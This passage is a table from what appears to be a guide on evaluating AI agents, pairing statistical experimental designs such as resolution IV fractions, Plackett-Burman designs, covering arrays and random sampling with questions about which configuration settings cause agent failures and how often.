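The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know and on how much work each new configuration takes.

| Question | If configurations are expensive | If a script can switch every setting |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six to eight factors matter most? | 16-configuration fraction with resolution IV | Full factorial with a few samples per configuration |
| Which of nine to 11 factors matter most? | 32-configuration fraction with resolution IV, or a 12-configuration Plackett-Burman design if that is too many | Random sampling |
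| How do a few suspected factors combine? | Full factorial for up to four factors, resolution V for five or more | Full factorial |
| Does any pair or triple of settings cause a common failure? | Covering array with enough samples per configuration to see the failure | Random sampling or a full factorial |
| Does an unsuspected combination of many settings cause a failure? | No design here is reliable | Full factorial if the budget allows, otherwise random sampling |
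| How often will the agent fail in deployment? | The most common real configurations, weighted by use | Random sampling at the frequencies of real use |
| How high is the failure rate in the worst configuration? | Fraction, then new samples of the predicted worst configuration | Full factorial or random sampling, then new samples of the highest-scoring configurations |
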